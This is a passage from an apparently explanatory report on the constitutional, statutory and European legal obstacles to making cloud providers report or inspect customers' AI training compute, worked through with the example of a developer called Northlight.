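If a law made providers inspect customers' computing jobs, a court would first have to decide whether the provider was acting for the government, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons. Lu finds no single test for when such a company becomes a government agent. Some federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government. Others also consider how much the government controlled the search. In the Sixth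 and Eighth Circuits, government compulsion can be enough to make the company a government agent.

The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In another *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google had compared the hashes of a user's files with those of known images. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent, because no law required the comparison. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had its own business reasons for monitoring its service.

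Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report what they knew and did not order them to search. A duty to inspect training data would be different because it would require a search. Providers could point to their terms of service, which already forbid some harmful uses, but they would struggle to show that they had an independent reason for monitoring if they began only after a new law required it.

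This complicates the case for prescribing minimum checks, because a customer could more easily argue that the provider was acting as the government's agent if the government required the checks. The risk is smaller if the checks use only the provider's own allocation, power and network records, in which the customer has a weaker claim to privacy.

When a private company has searched a file for its own reasons, the government may repeat the search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the government exceeded Google's search by opening files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed similar searches, and the Sixth relied on a finding that Google's matching was reliable. A classifier that detects AI training is much less reliable than a hash match. The one described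 earlier wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads, so its alarm would be a poor justification in any of these courts for opening a customer's files without a warrant.

The customer would also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts have treated locking a container as evidence that its owner expects privacy, and many legal scholars compare encrypting a file to locking a container. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected a message merely because it is hard to understand. His critics reply that a modern encryption key is impossible to guess, unlike a foreign language, which anyone can learn. *Chatrie* makes this dispute less important, because the majority's comparison with emails and documents did not depend on encryption.

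A provider could instead ask for consent in its contract. Courts disagree on how far this works:

- In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a court held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scan of his files by accepting its terms of service.
- In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that a customer still had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails, although the provider had reserved a right of access.
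- In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a court distinguished a passing reference to law enforcement from a policy that clearly warned users the company would assist it.

Consent would be more convincing in a frontier developer's contract than in terms that most consumers never read. Northlight's lawyers could negotiate a clause letting the provider report chips, dates and GPU-hours but not inspect code, data or weights. But if the law required every provider to demand access to workloads, Northlight could not rent chips without agreeing, and a court might doubt that its consent was voluntary.

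### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a more immediate obstacle to reporting billing records than the Fourth Amendment, and critics cited it against Commerce's 2024 proposal. It covers companies that provide "computer storage or processing services" to the public, almost the same words that Commerce used to define a cloud provider. Salgado and Litt (2024) explain in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the Act requires legal process, such as a subpoena, with few exceptions, one of which is the customer's consent. Salgado directed Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years, and Litt was the chief lawyer for the US director of national intelligence.

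Another exception covers emergencies, but CDT points out that it requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The national emergency behind the Commerce proposal would not qualify. Salgado and Litt add that neither an executive order nor a regulation can override a statute. The 1986 Act is later and more specific than the 1970s emergency-powers law that Commerce relied on, so courts would normally apply the 1986 Act.

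The legal process the government needs depends on the information it wants. According to CDT, the government could get a customer's name, address and means of payment with a subpoena, but might need a court order for records of the IP addresses used to access an account. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, also objected to making providers log those addresses continuously.

The comments focused on identity and payment details, but the Act probably protects GPU-hours too. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* quotes the Act's ban on disclosing information "pertaining to a subscriber or customer". A total of 43.2 million GPU-hours under Northlight's name seems to fit that description. Even the simplest attestation could therefore be unlawful if a provider sent it to a regulator without a subpoena, a court order or consent.

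The most reliable way around this would be for Congress to write an exception into the law that creates the attestation duty. A state could not do the same, because it cannot override the federal Act. The customer could also consent in its rental contract, or the provider could give the signed statement to Northlight, which would then send it to the regulator. The Act restricts what a provider gives the government, not what a customer chooses to file, and the provider's digital signature would stop Northlight from changing the figures.

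The United States Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) also restricts what providers can show outside auditors. It prohibits them from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone, not only to the government. A provider would normally need consent to show an auditor a customer's stored messages, but it could share its billing database more easily.

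The Act may not cover every arrangement. SpaceX rents an entire data centre to Anthropic, and a court might find that such a deal is not a service "to the public". The same argument would be stronger for xAI, which uses its parent company's machines.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a mandatory report counts as speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), however, the government may require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu expects courts to accept reports of names, payment details and computing use, which providers already record.

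A provider would have a stronger objection if it had to judge whether a model could help hackers, as the 2024 proposal required. That judgment is a prediction about someone else's product, which the provider may not be able to access. An estimate of training compute is only partly factual, because it combines recorded GPU-hours with an assumed utilisation. A duty to give a range, as in the specimen filing, would therefore be easier to defend than a duty to answer yes or no.

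Lu also argues that the government would compel speech if it forced providers to write software to decrypt customers' data. The Supreme Court has not settled this question. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get past the security of an iPhone a gunman had used. Apple objected partly on First Amendment grounds, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts ruled on the objection.

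Some courts have treated encryption code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covered encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But that case concerned a restriction on sharing code, and a decryption tool might run inside a data centre without anyone outside reading its code. Critics of Lu's position argue that such code is purely functional. Lu replies that encryption also expresses a provider's public commitment to privacy, and that a backdoor would force the provider to contradict that commitment.

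This reply is more persuasive for a general backdoor than for a counter that reports only training compute. Lu thinks a backdoor into every customer's account would probably fail even if its purpose was national security, because very few accounts would involve dangerous models. A narrow counter would affect fewer customers and would not break the provider's promise about their data.

### European law and trade secrets

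The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, protects information about identifiable people. That includes the name and 40% stake of Northlight's founder, but not the company's GPU-hours. CDT warned that Commerce's proposal to make providers keep identity records for two years after an account closed would conflict with the GDPR, which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a country that applies the GDPR. A provider subject to both systems would need another legal ground for keeping records that only American law required.

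Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights and training methods are obvious examples, but a detailed usage log might also qualify if competitors could use it to predict a model release. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 does not stop EU or national laws from requiring companies to give trade secrets to public authorities. In the United States, federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime.

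These protections reduce the risk of giving secrets to a regulator, but they do not prevent theft, and a central database of every developer's training runs would be an attractive target. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human-rights groups, warned that governments would also demand the customer data that providers store. Regulators could limit the damage by collecting totals and leaving the detailed logs with the provider.

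### Foreign customers

An American reporting duty may conflict with the law of the country where a customer or data centre is located. If Northlight rented its chips in Frankfurt instead of Ohio, the provider might have to report the founder's details to Washington. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the provider might find another legal ground for the transfer. The EU's Data Act similarly requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU, which might include usage logs, when this would break EU or national law. The provider could then face penalties in the EU for reporting and in the United States for refusing.

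Commerce's 2024 proposal avoided part of this problem by excluding American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The November 2026 export rule is broader because it applies to the chips wherever they go, so a German operator may have to collect information about a Chinese customer's owners to comply with American law. A conflict is most likely when the operator applies for a licence or the bureau asks for its records.

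Foreign customers may also have less protection under the US Constitution. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a nonresident foreigner's property in Mexico. Northlight's files in Ohio would be a harder case because they are in the United States. A duty limited to foreign customers might therefore face fewer constitutional challenges but cause more resentment abroad.

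There is already some evidence of that resentment. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which said that President Biden's AI order would help reinforce "American dominance" by slowing foreign development. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could affect American providers' ability to sell to foreign governments, and CDT adds that some customers might move to less secure providers. Providers could instead report to the authorities in the country where the data centre is, and those authorities could share the figures with the US government under an agreement. This would remove much of the legal conflict, but negotiating the agreements could take years.

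### Narrower reports

Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measurements that providers already have. A law could also require less detail, though this would make the reports somewhat less useful to the regulator. The table shows the choices for Northlight's 90-day rental.

| What the provider reports | What the regulator learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Daily allocation log | How many chips Northlight had each day | May reveal its business plans |
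| One total | Northlight used 43.2 million GPU-hours | Still a customer record under the Stored Communications Act |
| A range | Northlight used 30 to 60 million GPU-hours | Too wide for checking the developer's own figure closely |
| A notice | Northlight passed a limit | Does not show by how much |
| A total for all customers | How much computing the provider supplied | Does not identify any developer |

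Combining customers' figures protects privacy only if there are enough customers. If a provider rents a whole data centre to one developer, the site's total is that developer's total. The regulator could publish figures for several providers together, but it would still need customers' names to enforce a rule about particular training runs.

A narrow report also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Lu acknowledges that regulators have to choose between information that is easy to measure and information more closely related to risk. Regulators could collect the narrow report routinely and ask for more only when it did not match the developer's own account. The mismatch would give them a specific reason to seek a subpoena or court order for the detailed logs.
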